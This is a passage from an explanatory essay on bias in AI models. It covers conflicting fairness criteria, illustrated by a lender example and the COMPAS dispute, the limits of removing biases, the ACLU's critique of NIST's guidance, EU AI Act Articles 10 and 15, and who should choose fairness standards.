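A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be refused. The three rates are linked by a formula, in which the base rate is the share of the group who would default:

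false-positive rate = detection × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

With 80% precision and 80% detection, the first part is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2 for both groups. The last part is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for group B, so the model wrongly flags 20% of reliable applicants in group A and 5% in group B. As long as the model detects some defaulters, all three rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags a reliable applicant. Waters and Honenberger cite general results of this kind by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017). The lender's model also fails a fourth criterion, demographic parity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

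This conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk, so critics called the program biased. Hellström and colleagues note that it is biased by some criteria and fair by others.

Although the criteria conflict, people can still choose the one that matters most. Waters and Honenberger recommend demographic parity when people's characteristics should make no difference, as with emergency payments to all citizens. They suggest equal false-positive or false-negative rates when one of these errors is especially damaging, as in decisions about loans or pretrial release. For advertising and recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, they prefer equal precision. Equal precision doesn't guarantee equal overall accuracy,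 although they associate the two. The lender's model is equally precise for both groups, but its predictions are correct for 80% of applicants in group A and 92% in group B.

After choosing a criterion, the lender must still decide how to satisfy it. It could equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly refusing 120 more reliable applicants in group B. Both rates would then be 20%, but precision in group B would fall to 50% and nobody in group A would be better off. A more accurate model would be a better remedy. If precision and detection both rose to 95%, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The criteria would still conflict, but the gap between the false-positive rates would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4. Some unfairness must remain by one measure or another, but that is a poor reason not to reduce it.

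The base rates may also be wrong. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so arrests can exaggerate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods. Hellström and colleagues warn of a vicious circle if a model trained on those arrests then decides where to send the police. Waters and Honenberger would check the data for sampling or measurement errors before choosing among fairness criteria. If they found none, they would ask whether the real difference is itself unfair and, if so, avoid decisions that prolong it.

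### Removing a bias can hide it or move it

Setting a word's gender score to zero left most of the gender information in the vectors, and suppressing one shortcut can increase the errors caused by another. Deleting a sensitive attribute from the data has a similar weakness. Hellström and colleagues explain that if designers remove race, the model may use area code or hairstyle as a proxy. Without a record of race, the designers also can't easily measure whether the model treats racial groups differently.

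Balancing the data can also introduce a new bias. Bridewell and colleagues imagine a dataset with too few low-income households, where the dataset's owners correct the shortage by adding households from one convenient region. A model trained on the new dataset may learn the peculiarities of that region and fail elsewhere. Bridewell and colleagues think the only solution is often to alternate between testing the model and improving the data.

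But removal sometimes works. Retraining one layer made bird classifiers much better at handling mismatched backgrounds, and moving the coin in a few training levels made game-playing agents much more likely to pursue it. The failures mostly show that designers should test again after a correction, using a different measure from the one they corrected, not that they should leave a harmful bias alone. Leaving a bias in place may make it easier to see, but that does little for the people it harms.

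### Identification without a duty to act

The case for elimination is strong because it requires developers to correct a harmful bias once they have found it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the GPT-4o update behaved oddly, but the company released it anyway. Even if the lender above publishes its false-positive rates, the 100 reliable applicants in group A still have no loan. Waters and Honenberger, who themselves defend some biases, worry that people will ignore warnings about harmful ones because "bias, after all, is inevitable and often good".

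The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) raised this problem in its comments on the draft of Special Publication 1270. It asked NIST to develop a way to judge when a bias, or the risk of one, becomes intolerable in a given application. It also asked NIST to show, in its description of how developers build AI, where they may decide to stop work on a tool. Without such a limit, developers can "manage" a bias by recording it and continuing to work on the tool.

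The ACLU also asked for standards on audits and their public release, and for organisations to count oversight, safeguards and compensation for misjudged people as costs of the system. Counting these costs could change some decisions about whether to build a model. For example, if a system would save an agency $1 million a year but proper oversight and compensation would cost $1.2 million, it would look worthwhile only if the people it misjudged bore part of the cost.

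Supporters of identification can fairly answer that Schwartz and colleagues include reducing bias among their goals. But their guidance has no legal force, so an organisation that finds a harmful bias can ignore it. A legal duty to eliminate every known bias might discourage companies from looking for biases, because they would have to remove any they found. A workable rule would probably need to require companies to search for biases and respond proportionately to those they find.

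Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act has roughly this form. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Providers must consider the place and setting where the system will be used, a requirement that would cover a car trained only in Pittsburgh.

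As adopted in 2024, the article also allowed providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception addresses the difficulty of measuring unequal treatment between groups when the data do not record who belongs to them.

Article 10 does not require providers to eliminate all bias. It names particular harms, so a preference for texture over shape would matter only if it contributed to one of them. It also does not define "appropriate" or specify which fairness criterion to use. The article covers only data, but an objective or a learning method can produce a bias even from accurate and representative data. Article 15 of the Act addresses one such case by requiring providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later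 inputs.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, people harmed by such systems have to rely on other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection.

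### Who chooses the standard

Comparing a model with its designers' intentions cannot reveal a fault in the intentions. A model that draws electoral districts to weaken some citizens' votes may do exactly what its designers wanted. In a less extreme case, the ACLU points out that traditional US credit scores leave out years of on-time rent and utility payments, despite public calls to include them. A model could reproduce these scores without error and still underrate reliable tenants who have never had a mortgage. Removing every departure from the intended rule would not help these tenants, because the fault would be in the choice of what to count.

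Article 10 has a similar gap where it uses the system's "intended purpose" as the standard for data, because the provider specifies that purpose. Its references to fundamental rights and discrimination are a stronger check, since the provider can't choose those standards. US law offers some outside standards too. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment (treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex) from disparate impact (when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group). They add that, when they were writing, US regulators and courts had no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias.

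The law leaves many decisions open, and the ACLU argues that designers should not make them alone. It wants affected communities to have a say at every stage, including whether to adopt a tool at all, and objects that NIST's draft focused mostly on experts and end users. The end user of a tool that screens reports of child abuse is a welfare worker, but the family under investigation may lose a child. Similarly, a judge uses a risk score to help decide whether a defendant goes to jail.

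Involving the people a model affects would bring in objections that designers and their customers have little reason to raise, but it would not produce agreement. In child welfare, parents may most fear a false accusation, while a child in danger needs the agency to miss as few cases as possible. With a given model, lowering one risk generally raises the other. The ACLU says that when a public agency makes this choice, the public must be able to review and debate the values and policies built into its tools. A private lender has no comparable obligation to let applicants debate its model, so outside pressure on its choice of standard comes mainly from regulators, courts and competitors.
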